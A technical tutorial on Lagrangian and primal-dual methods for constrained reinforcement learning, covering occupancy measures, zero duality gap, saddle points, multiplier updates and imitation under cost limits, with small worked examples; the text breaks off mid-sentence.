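# Lagrangian methods for safe reinforcement learning, with return and with imitation as the objective

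## Decision problems with a cost limit, and learning from an expert

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which measures damage, energy use, time in a danger zone or anything else the designer wants to keep down. The program must then find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit. Lagrangian methods turn this limit into a penalty on cost, weighted by an adjustable multiplier, and search for the behaviour and the multiplier together. The same approach applies when there is no reward to maximise and the program learns by imitating an expert.

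### Return, cost and the limit

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the learner is in a state s_t and chooses an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state s and action a. The first state is drawn from a fixed distribution μ. The learner's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it puts all its probability on one action in each state, and random otherwise.

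Each step earns a reward r(s,a). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so a policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of 100 when γ = 0.99. Multiplying the return by 1−γ gives an average reward per step that is easier to interpret and gives more weight to early steps.

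A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost c(s,a) alongside the reward, and a limit d on the expected cost per step:

maximise (1−γ) E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to (1−γ) E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and a problem is feasible if such a policy exists. The usual reference for this framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) cites for its definition. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents the framework as standard and illustrates it with a controller that must keep a process from getting too hot. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a method for safe reinforcement learning, starts from the same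 setup.

Papers state the limit in different ways. Many limit the discounted total cost, so a limit of d per step becomes d/(1−γ). For example, 0.3 per step becomes 30 in total when γ = 0.99. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) requires extra rewards to stay above a floor instead of limiting costs, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

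### From policies to occupancy measures

The return in a CMDP is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities π(a|s). The standard tools of convex optimisation therefore cannot be applied directly to optimise over these probabilities, because they rely on every local optimum being a global one.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves with a small example that the return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. One action leads from a first state to a second, and one action in the second state collects a reward R. If the policy picks these actions with probabilities x and y, the return is xyR, ignoring discounting. The return is R for the policy (1,1) and 0 for the policy (0,0). The policy halfway between them, (½,½), has a return of R/4, whereas a concave function would have to be at least R/2 there, the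 average of its values at the two ends.

The same product is not convex either. The policies (1,0) and (0,1) both earn nothing, yet the policy halfway between them earns R/4. If R is instead a cost and the limit is zero, (1,0) and (0,1) are both feasible but their average isn't, so the set of feasible policies can be non-convex.

The remedy is a change of variable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

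ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

If the process stopped with probability 1−γ after every step, ρ(s,a) would be the probability that (s,a) is the last pair before the stop. The factor 1−γ makes the entries of ρ sum to one. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omit this factor, so their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1−γ).

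The change of variable makes reward and cost linear in the unknown ρ. The average reward per step is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, written ⟨ρ,r⟩, and the expected cost per step is ⟨ρ,c⟩. In the example above, the product xy is, up to discounting, a single entry of ρ, which gives the share of time spent on the rewarding pair.

Not every table of non-negative numbers that sum to one is the occupancy measure of some policy. A learner cannot spend half its time in a state that it can hardly ever reach. The valid tables are those that satisfy the Bellman flow constraints, one equation for each state s:

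Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), with every ρ(s,a) ≥ 0

The left side is the time spent in s. The right side is the part that comes from starting in s plus the part that flows in from state-action pairs, including those at s itself. Summing the equations over all states gives total = (1−γ) + γ · total, so the total must be one and doesn't need a separate constraint.

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations. The converse also holds, and the whole approach rests on it. Given a ρ that satisfies the constraints, one reads off a policy by asking what share of the time in s goes to each action:

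π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′)

Syed and colleagues prove that ρ is the occupancy measure of this policy. They fix π and set the time it spends on each state-action pair equal to π(a|s) times the right-hand side of the flow constraint, which gives a system of linear equations. Both the true occupancy measure of π and the given ρ solve this system. Because γ is below 1, each diagonal entry of the system's matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its column, which makes the matrix invertible. The system therefore has only one solution, so the two are equal.

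The formula divides zero by zero at states where ρ is zero for every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the policy choose uniformly among the actions there. Any other choice would work as well, since the policy never reaches those states.

The flow constraints are all linear equations and inequalities, so the valid occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that is convex, closed and bounded (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*). Convexity means that if ρ₁ and ρ₂ are valid, so is any weighted average αρ₁ + (1−α)ρ₂. This average corresponds to tossing a weighted coin once at the start, then following either π₁ or π₂ throughout. By another theorem of Syed and colleagues, a single policy that depends only on the current state achieves the same return as the coin toss.

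At each state, that single policy weights π₁ and π₂ by how much time each spends there, so it is generally not their average. In the two-step example, choosing between (1,1) and (0,0) with a fair coin gives an expected return of R/2. The policy (0,0) never reaches the second state, so only (1,1) counts there, and the combined policy is (½,1). Its expected return is also R/2, twice that of the average (½,½).

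With ρ as the variable, the CMDP becomes

maximise ⟨ρ,r⟩ over the valid ρ, subject to ⟨ρ,c⟩ ≤ d

This problem is a linear program. The cost limit adds one linear constraint to the polytope of occupancy measures, so the feasible set is still convex. Considering only memoryless policies loses nothing, because every policy that depends on the past has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. Similar results hold beyond finite problems. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* gives a linear program for countably many states and actions, and Paternain and colleagues rely on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures when states and actions are continuous.

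Large problems are still hard to solve, even though the underlying problem is convex. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states to list, and a learner usually doesn't know P and has to learn about it by acting.

### Experts and demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the reward. In driving, an example Syed and colleagues take from earlier work, it is easy to list what matters (speed, the position of other cars, the terrain) but hard to say how much each should count. However, it is easy to record good driving.

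In this literature, an expert is a human or program that acts in the same environment as the learner, following some policy π_E. The learner cannot inspect π_E and has only demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the states the expert met and the actions it took. Ho and Ermon study a strict version of learning from an expert, in which the learner receives no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more data during training.

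We can estimate the expert's occupancy measure, ρ_E, from the demonstrations by giving each recorded step t a weight of (1−γ)γ^t, adding up the weights for each state-action pair, and averaging over the trajectories. The estimate improves with more trajectories and with longer ones. A trajectory of H steps misses a fraction γ^H of the total weight, which at γ = 0.99 is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500.

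There are two broad ways to use such data. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Occupancy matching instead tries to bring the learner's ρ close to ρ_E. Since ρ depends on where the learner's own actions lead, this normally requires runs in the environment as well as recordings. The adversarial method of Ho and Ermon is an example of occupancy matching.

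A perfect clone would match the expert's occupancy measure, but the two approaches differ when the clone is imperfect. A small mistake can carry the learner into a state that the expert rarely or never visited. The recordings offer little guidance there, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this compounding of errors and a standard countermeasure called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. DAgger requires an expert who is available to answer questions, which the strict version of the task rules out.

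How much the error compounds depends on the kind of problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarizes earlier theory showing that, in discrete settings, the gap between a clone's error in training and its error in use grows at most with the square of the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as they are for most robots, the error can grow exponentially, even if the system being controlled is stable. The same paper shows that expert data that cover the states well prevent this compounding, even under unstable dynamics.

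### An example with two actions

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show how these parts work together. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, and "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0. The learner picks fast with probability p, and the limit on expected cost per step is d = 0.3.

| | Reward | Cost | Learner's probability | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | p | 0.6 |
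| Slow | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | 0.4 |

Since the state never changes, the flow constraint requires only that ρ(fast) and ρ(slow) sum to one. The occupancy measure is therefore (p, 1−p) for any discount factor, and the polytope of valid occupancy measures is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast". The expected reward and expected cost per step are both p. Return increases with p, and the cost limit caps p at 0.3, so the return-maximising solution is p = 0.3.

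That answer requires a random policy. The only deterministic policies are the two ends of the segment. One gets no reward, and the other has a cost of 1 per step, more than three times the limit. Zahavy and colleagues recall that for any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the learner would never need to randomise without a limit. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) attributes to Altman the observation that this need not hold under constraints.

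Geometry explains why. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, and the corners of the original polytope are deterministic policies. The cost limit slices through some of the edges between them and creates new corners partway along. An edge joins two deterministic policies that differ in a single state, so with one cost limit some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. In the example that state is the only one there is, and the cut falls three tenths of the way from slow to fast. (A learner that kept count of the steps could manage without chance when γ is close to one, by going fast on a fixed schedule whose discounted share comes to 0.3. A policy that looks only at the state has no such option here.)

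The expert picks fast with probability 0.6, so a long recording would show fast in about six steps out of ten. Because there is only one state, the learner cannot drift into states the expert did not visit, and behavioural cloning and occupancy matching would both learn p = 0.6. That policy has an expected cost of 0.6 per step, twice the limit.

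## The Lagrangian, its saddle point and what the multiplier leaves undetermined

The two-action problem is small enough to solve by inspection. For a larger problem one would like to use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, but most of these algorithms maximise a single reward and have no place for a separate limit. The Lagrangian method gets around this by moving the cost into the reward. It charges the learner a price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, for every unit of expected cost above d, and credits the learner at the same price for every unit below:

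L(ρ,λ) = ⟨ρ,r⟩ − λ(⟨ρ,c⟩ − d)

Reward and cost are both linear in ρ, so the Lagrangian L equals ⟨ρ, r − λc⟩ + λd. Because λd does not depend on the policy, maximising L for a fixed λ is an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward r(s,a) − λc(s,a). With several costs, each has its own multiplier and the penalties add up.

Designers often subtract a weighted cost from the reward and tune the weight by hand. Paternain and colleagues argue that this can be as hard as the learning problem, because no simple relation connects the weight to the cost of the resulting policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the right weight also depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner usually doesn't know. The Lagrangian method treats the weight λ as a second unknown and solves for it.

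### The dual function

Fix a policy and choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, λ = 0 does this, and L is then just the return. If the policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. The policy with the largest minimum is therefore the best feasible policy:

max over ρ of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(ρ,λ) ] = P*

Here P* is the highest return per step that any feasible policy achieves. The method works with the opposite order, in which the price comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response defines the dual function:

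g(λ) = max over ρ of L(ρ,λ)

For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on P*. A feasible policy has ⟨ρ,c⟩ ≤ d, so the constraint term in L is nonnegative and L(ρ,λ) is at least the policy's return. Since g(λ) is the maximum of L(ρ,λ) over all policies, it is at least the return of every feasible policy. This is weak duality, and it does not require convexity. The dual problem minimizes the bound over λ ≥ 0, giving D* = min g(λ), and the difference D* − P* is the duality gap.

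The dual problem has only one unknown per cost, however many states there are. It is also convex, because g is a maximum of functions that are each linear in λ. But g is hard to evaluate, since each evaluation requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

In the two-action example, the return and the expected cost are both p, so the Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ

When λ < 1, the coefficient of p is positive, so the best response is to always choose fast, and g(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ > 1, the best response is to always choose slow, and g(λ) = 0.3λ.

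| λ | Best p | Expected cost of that policy | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | any | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The lowest value is 0.3, at λ* = 1. This equals the return of the constrained optimum p = 0.3, so the duality gap is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

The duality gap would not be zero if the learner could use only deterministic policies. The best feasible policy would then be "always slow", with a return of 0. The dual function would stay the same, because at every λ one of the two deterministic policies already maximises the Lagrangian. D* would therefore still be 0.3, and the gap would be 0.3. Randomising between the two policies closes the gap because it can achieve any combination of return and cost on the line between them.

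Paternain and colleagues prove that with random policies there is no duality gap, even in larger problems, when rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. The result holds even though the return is not concave in the action probabilities. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, call the proof standard and cite Altman's 1999 book for it. Paternain and colleagues' version covers continuous states and actions.

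The proof depends on how the highest return changes with the cost limit. Let v(x) be the highest return of any policy whose expected cost is at most x, so that v(d) = P*, and let v(x) = −∞ if no such policy exists. The first step is to show that v is concave.

Take two limits x₁ and x₂, with optimal occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex, so for any α between 0 and 1 some policy has the occupancy measure αρ₁ + (1−α)ρ₂. Cost is linear in ρ, so this policy costs at most αx₁ + (1−α)x₂. Its return is exactly αv(x₁) + (1−α)v(x₂), and the best policy under the averaged limit can only do better. This is the definition of concavity. (If either limit is impossible to meet, the right-hand side is −∞ and the inequality holds trivially.)

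Paternain and colleagues then invoke a general theorem, Fenchel–Moreau, to get from a concave v to a zero gap. A direct argument is short. A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at d. Call the slope of this line λ*. It cannot be negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best return. For every x,

v(x) ≤ v(d) + λ*(x − d)

Any policy with expected cost x = ⟨ρ,c⟩ has return at most v(x), so ⟨ρ,r⟩ ≤ P* + λ*(⟨ρ,c⟩ − d). Moving the last term to the left gives L(ρ,λ*) ≤ P*. This holds for every policy, so g(λ*) ≤ P*. Weak duality gives the reverse inequality, so g(λ*) = P*.

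Slater's condition guarantees that the touching line has a finite slope. If d is the smallest cost any policy can achieve, v drops to −∞ immediately to the left of d, and in a continuous problem the only touching line might be vertical. With finitely many states and actions, v consists of finitely many straight pieces, so a line with finite slope touches v even at this d, and the gap is zero whenever the problem is feasible. But every steeper line through the same point also touches v, so there is no largest optimal multiplier. In the two-action example with a limit of 0, the dual function is the larger of 1 − λ and 0, and every λ ≥ 1 minimises it.

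A conference reviewer of Paternain and colleagues' paper objected that Slater's condition is normally used in convex problems, where it already implies a zero gap, so the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. After their reply, the reviewer accepted that the result isn't trivial. Slater's condition requires only that some policy satisfy the constraints with slack. The zero gap also needs the concavity of v, which follows from the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

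### The multiplier as a price

The inequality v(x) ≤ v(d) + λ*(x − d) also means that if the designer raises the limit by a small amount, the best return rises by at most λ* times that amount. In the example, v(x) = x for limits between 0 and 1, so loosening the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the best return from 0.3 to 0.4, the rate that λ* = 1 implies. λ* is a local rate, and for large changes it gives only an upper bound. Loosening the limit from 0.3 to 1.5, for example, raises the best return only to 1, because the learner is already going fast all the time once the limit reaches 1.

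The optimal multiplier is not always unique. At a limit of 1, v has slope 1 on the left and slope 0 on the right, so every λ from 0 to 1 minimises the dual function. The smallest of these multipliers is the gain per unit from loosening the limit, and the largest is the loss per unit from tightening it.

λ* is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. Doubling all the rewards doubles it, but changing both reward and cost from per-step averages to discounted totals does not change it. This dependence on reward and cost scales is one reason a penalty weight that works in one task may be much too large or too small in another.

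Slater's condition limits how high the price can be. Let ρ̄ be a policy whose expected cost is at most d − ξ, for some slack ξ > 0. Since g(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the value of L for ρ̄:

P* = g(λ*) ≥ ⟨ρ̄,r⟩ + λ*ξ, and hence λ* ≤ (P* − ⟨ρ̄,r⟩) / ξ

In the example, the policy p = 0.1 has return 0.1 and slack 0.2, so the bound is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1, which equals λ*. A worse policy can give a looser bound. If there were a third action with reward −1 and cost 0, always choosing it would leave a slack of 0.3 and give a bound of 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3, although λ* would still be 1.

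An algorithm can use this bound to limit its search for λ. P* isn't known in advance, but when rewards lie between 0 and 1, P* is at most 1, so λ* is at most 1/ξ. Ding and colleagues let λ range over an interval twice as long, from 0 to 2/ξ in per-step units. With p = 0.1 as the known safe policy, that interval is 0 to 10.

The extra room helps separate a shortfall in return from a violation of the limit. A policy's shortfall is P* minus its return. Suppose an analysis shows that this shortfall plus C times the policy's excess cost e is at most δ. The shortfall can be negative, because a policy that breaks the limit may have a return above P*. But an excess of e can raise the return above P* by at most λ*e, so δ is at least (C − λ*)e. If C is at least 2λ*, then e is at most 2δ/C, which bounds the violation alone.

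### The saddle point

When the gap is zero, an optimal occupancy measure ρ* and an optimal multiplier λ* satisfy two inequalities, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use in their analysis of constrained problems:

L(ρ,λ*) ≤ L(ρ*,λ*) ≤ L(ρ*,λ) for every valid ρ and every λ ≥ 0

Such a pair is a saddle point. The left inequality means that no other policy has a higher Lagrangian than ρ* when the multiplier is λ*, and the right inequality means that no other multiplier lowers the Lagrangian of ρ*.

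The converse is also true: the policy in any saddle point solves the constrained problem. If ρ* exceeded the limit, raising λ would lower L(ρ*,λ) forever and the right inequality would fail, so ρ* is feasible. If ρ* had slack and λ* were positive, lowering λ would reduce the credit for that slack, and the inequality would fail again. Hence

λ*(⟨ρ*,c⟩ − d) = 0

This is complementary slackness, which means that either the multiplier λ* is zero or ρ* meets the constraint with equality. L(ρ*,λ*) therefore equals the return of ρ*, and by the left inequality no feasible policy has a higher return.

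In the two-action example, the only saddle point is p = 0.3 with λ = 1. L equals 0.3 there and stays at 0.3 if only p or only λ changes. If the limit were 1.2, the learner could always go fast and stay below the limit, so λ* would be zero.

### When a neural network represents the policy

The proof that the duality gap is zero assumes that every policy is available. In practice the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ, and the occupancy measures of the policies it can represent need not form a convex set. The network may therefore be unable to represent the mixture of two policies that the proof relies on.

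Paternain and colleagues bound the damage for networks that can closely approximate every policy. They assume that, for some ε, every policy π has a θ for which the absolute differences between the action probabilities of π and of the network sum to at most ε in every state. The occupancy measures can differ by more, because a different action can lead to different later states. Let Δ be the discounted total difference between the two occupancy measures. Each step adds at most ε to the difference carried over from the step before, so Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε/(1−γ).

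Let D*_θ be the lowest value of the dual function when L is maximised over the network's policies only. If B_r and B_c bound the size of the rewards and costs, their result in per-step units is

P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1−γ)

The multiplier λ_ε is the optimal price when the limit is tighter by τ = B_c ε/(1−γ). (Paternain and colleagues print the same expression for discounted totals, where the derivation calls for a further factor of 1/(1−γ).)

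The upper bound holds because maximising over fewer policies can only lower the dual function. The lower bound follows from interpreting the multiplier as the rate at which the best return changes with the cost limit. The best policy under the tighter limit d − τ has a return of at least P* − λ_ε τ. Replacing it with the nearest network policy raises the cost by at most τ, so the network policy meets the original limit d, and lowers the return by at most B_r ε/(1−γ). Adding the two losses gives the bound. The network can therefore represent a feasible policy with at least this return.

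The bound's usefulness depends on ε and γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards and costs are at most 1. If ε = 0.001, then τ = 0.1, and the guaranteed value in the two-action example falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If ε = 0.01, then τ = 1, no policy can meet the tightened limit of −0.7, and the bound gives no guarantee. Paternain and colleagues say there is "almost no price to pay" for using parameters. A reviewer of their paper called that an exaggeration, since γ is usually close to 1 and ε measures the worst error over all states.

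A policy class that can produce every occupancy measure, at least in the limit, has no such loss. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) assumes such a class and Slater's condition, and obtains a zero duality gap and a bounded multiplier. Many practical networks are far less expressive. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that a typical network outputs only the mean and perhaps the variance of the action, so it cannot split its choices between two distant actions while avoiding those in between.

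Gradient training may not find the optimum even when the gap is small. The theorem assumes the true maximum of L over θ, but L is not concave in θ, so gradient ascent can stop elsewhere. In the earlier two-step problem, where the return is xyR, both derivatives are zero at x = y = 0, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves, although the best return is R.

To prove that their algorithm converges, Paternain and colleagues assume that the learner gets within δ of the true maximum of L for every λ ≥ 0, and δ also appears in the final error. In the stuck example, δ would be R, the entire achievable return. The reviewer found the assumption unrealistic for deep learning, where such guarantees are hard to obtain.

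Their experiment illustrates the role of the inner maximisation. An agent in a grid world must reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping states together, so that the policy had to treat them alike, widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. The policy is a table on a small map, so the experiment doesn't test whether a large network would get near the maximum.

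Ding and colleagues remove the assumption in a simpler setting. They prove that a particular gradient method converges to the global optimum when the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair and the algorithm can compute gradients exactly. Their guarantee applies to the average return and cost over all iterations, so the last policy may not be good.

### A correct multiplier without a policy

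Suppose the learner can solve every inner problem exactly and has found λ* = 1 in the two-action example. With this multiplier, the penalized reward for fast is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for slow. Every p then gives L = 0.3, so every policy is a best response, including those that break the limit, such as the expert's p = 0.6.

Adjusting λ does not help. The learner always goes fast if λ is slightly below 1 and always goes slow if λ is slightly above 1. No value of λ makes p = 0.3 the only best response. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this point with the same two actions and a limit of 3/4, where again λ* = 1 and all policies tie.

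Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum is among the best responses at λ*. It is feasible, so its Lagrangian at λ* is at least P*, which is also the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*. But when the constrained problem requires a random policy, some best responses at λ* are not constrained optima. Any fixed reward has a deterministic best response, so at least two policies must tie as best responses at λ*, and by linearity every mixture of their occupancy measures ties with them. Geometrically, the return under the adjusted reward r − λ*c is constant along the edge of the polytope that the cost limit cuts.

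Complementary slackness still distinguishes the tied policies. Only p = 0.3 has an expected cost of exactly 0.3, so only it forms a saddle point with λ = 1. But an algorithm given only the reward r − λ*c has no basis for selecting it. This problem does not arise if the best response at λ* is unique, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a strictly concave term in the objective makes it unique.

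A counterexample from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues shows how little λ* can reveal. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, with a third of the time in each place. (The example uses long-run averages in place of discounted ones.)

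The two requirements are floors, so the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ add a reward bonus for time in R₁ and R₂. If both are below 1, the best response spends half the time in R₀, which leaves too little for the other two places. If one exceeds 1 and is the larger of the two, the best response stays in the corresponding place forever. The only remaining candidate with the right dual value is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which gives 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the optimal share of time in R₀. The duality gap is zero, but with these multipliers every place gives a reward of 1 per step, so every policy is a best response and finding a good one is still the original problem.

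### Averaging the policies

The standard way to recover a solution is to combine the policies that the learner meets while it adjusts λ. The usual adjustment raises the price after a policy that costs too much and lowers it after one that costs too little. If C_k is the expected cost of the policy in round k and η is a step size, the update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(C_k − d))

With η = 0.1, λ starting at 0 and ties going to slow, the two-action learner goes fast for the first 15 rounds, and λ climbs to 1.05. It then repeats a ten-round cycle of three fast rounds and seven slow ones. It keeps switching between the two extremes and never plays p = 0.3, but average cost and average return over each cycle are both exactly 0.3.

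This works generally when each policy is a best response to the current λ. Each update raises λ by at least η(C_k − d), so after K rounds the average excess cost is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If the multipliers stay bounded, this bound goes to zero as K grows. Slater's condition keeps them bounded because, when λ is large enough, every best response has a cost below d and the next update lowers λ.

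The average return is also close to optimal. Weak duality gives R_k − λ_k(C_k − d) ≥ P*, where R_k is the return in round k, so the return can fall below P* only in rounds when the cost is under the limit. Let B be the largest possible value of |C_k − d|. Squaring the update shows that λ² grows by at most 2ηλ_k(C_k − d) + η²B² in each round. Since λ² cannot be negative, the average of λ_k(C_k − d) over K rounds is at least −ηB²/2 − λ_0²/(2ηK), and the second term vanishes as K grows. In the long run, the average return is therefore at least P* − ηB²/2, and a smaller step size η brings this bound closer to P*.

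*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the same principle for convex problems in general. A dual method already computes a best response at every step, and averaging these responses with the method's own weights gives an approximate solution to the original problem.

In a sequential problem, the quantities to average are the occupancy measures, not the action probabilities. One can store all the policies and draw one at random at the start of each run, but the limit then holds only on average across runs. In the two-action example, the agent would go fast throughout three runs in ten. Storing the policies is also an obstacle, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their policies, and finding a single network that represents the mixture is hard.

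### Adding the multiplier to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose keeping the multiplier in use after training. Their policy takes the state s and the multiplier λ as inputs. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains the policy to give the best response to each. The agent updates λ only during operation. It acts for a fixed number of steps at the current λ, measures the costs incurred, updates λ by the rule above, and repeats.

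The multiplier then acts as a memory. While it stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the accumulated excess cost, or the accumulated shortfall when the constraint is a floor. When this total gets too high or too low, the policy switches to a different behaviour. In the three-place example, a deterministic agent with memory can cycle through R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ and spend exactly a third of its time in each, which no deterministic policy that depends only on the current place can do.

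Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements of each period's average rewards. They prove that the long-run average along a single trajectory meets every constraint with probability one, and that the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of P*. The constraint guarantee is stronger than the one obtained by drawing a stored policy at random, because it holds for each individual run. The theorem does not establish that the policy converges, and stopping the updates at an arbitrary moment could leave the agent with any of the extreme policies.

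Their simulation of the three-place problem behaves this way. The probability of staying in R₁ jumps between 0 and 1 as λ₁ crosses 1, and the average fraction of time spent there is a third. They also ran a conventional method that updates the policy by gradient steps while the multiplier changes. The multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts (short simulated runs), but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn the best response, and the violation grew in the meantime. The conventional method also used a multiplier step size 200 times smaller than the augmented method's, so their rollout counts aren't directly comparable.

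In a larger test, an agent in a square area had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four separate regions. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. The test supports the claim about constraints but provides no evidence about near-optimal return, because there was no other reward to maximise.

The method has drawbacks. The policy must learn good responses to a range of multiplier values, with one extra input for each constraint, and the agent must measure its costs while it operates. The guarantee also concerns long-run averages, in which an early excess eventually stops mattering, whereas discounting gives early steps more weight. If the two-action learner starts at λ = 0 and updates after every step, its 15 initial fast steps account for 14% of the total weight at γ = 0.99. The discounted cost is then about 0.39 per step, above the limit of 0.3, even though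 the long-run average equals the limit. Starting at λ = 1.05 avoids those 15 steps and brings the discounted cost just under the limit, but this requires knowing λ* approximately.

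## How algorithms search for the saddle point, and why they oscillate

The guarantees for averaged policies assume that the learner finds a best response to every λ. With a neural network, that would require a full training run each time λ changes. Practical algorithms instead improve the policy a little at the current λ, adjust λ a little in response to the measured cost, and repeat. Researchers call these primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable of the saddle-point problem and the multiplier λ is the dual variable.

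### One round of training

A common choice is to add the Lagrangian to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the action probabilities. Each round then has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to get Ĉ, an estimate of the policy's expected cost.
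3. Estimate two advantages for every recorded action. The reward advantage A_r is how much more reward follows the action than the policy usually earns from that state. The cost advantage A_c is the same difference in cost.
4. Update the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely.
5. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is the step size.

An action with A_r = 2 and A_c = 1 becomes more likely when λ = 1 and less likely when λ = 3. The maximum in the last step prevents a negative λ, which would reward the learner for causing damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents these steps as a small change to existing PPO code.

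In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate networks for reward and cost. Earlier algorithms trained one network to predict the combined reward r − λc, and its predictions became outdated when λ changed quickly. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1+λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1+λ). The weights sum to 1 (at λ = 9 they are 0.1 and 0.9), so a large λ can't produce an enormous policy update.

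In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 time steps per round and ran 20 iterations of policy updates on them. They started λ at 1 and used η = 0.035 for the ordinary update. A full run lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 rounds.

The policy gets more updates than λ because the excess cost Ĉ − d is the correct signal for moving λ only if the policy has already adapted to the current λ. If the policy still reflects an older, lower λ, its cost is too high, and λ keeps rising after it has passed the right value. Convergence proofs therefore let the policy settle on a fast time scale while λ moves on a slow one, an approach that Spoor and colleagues trace to a 2005 paper by Borkar. The drawback, as Stooke and colleagues point out, is that many policies may break the limit before a slow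 λ takes full effect.

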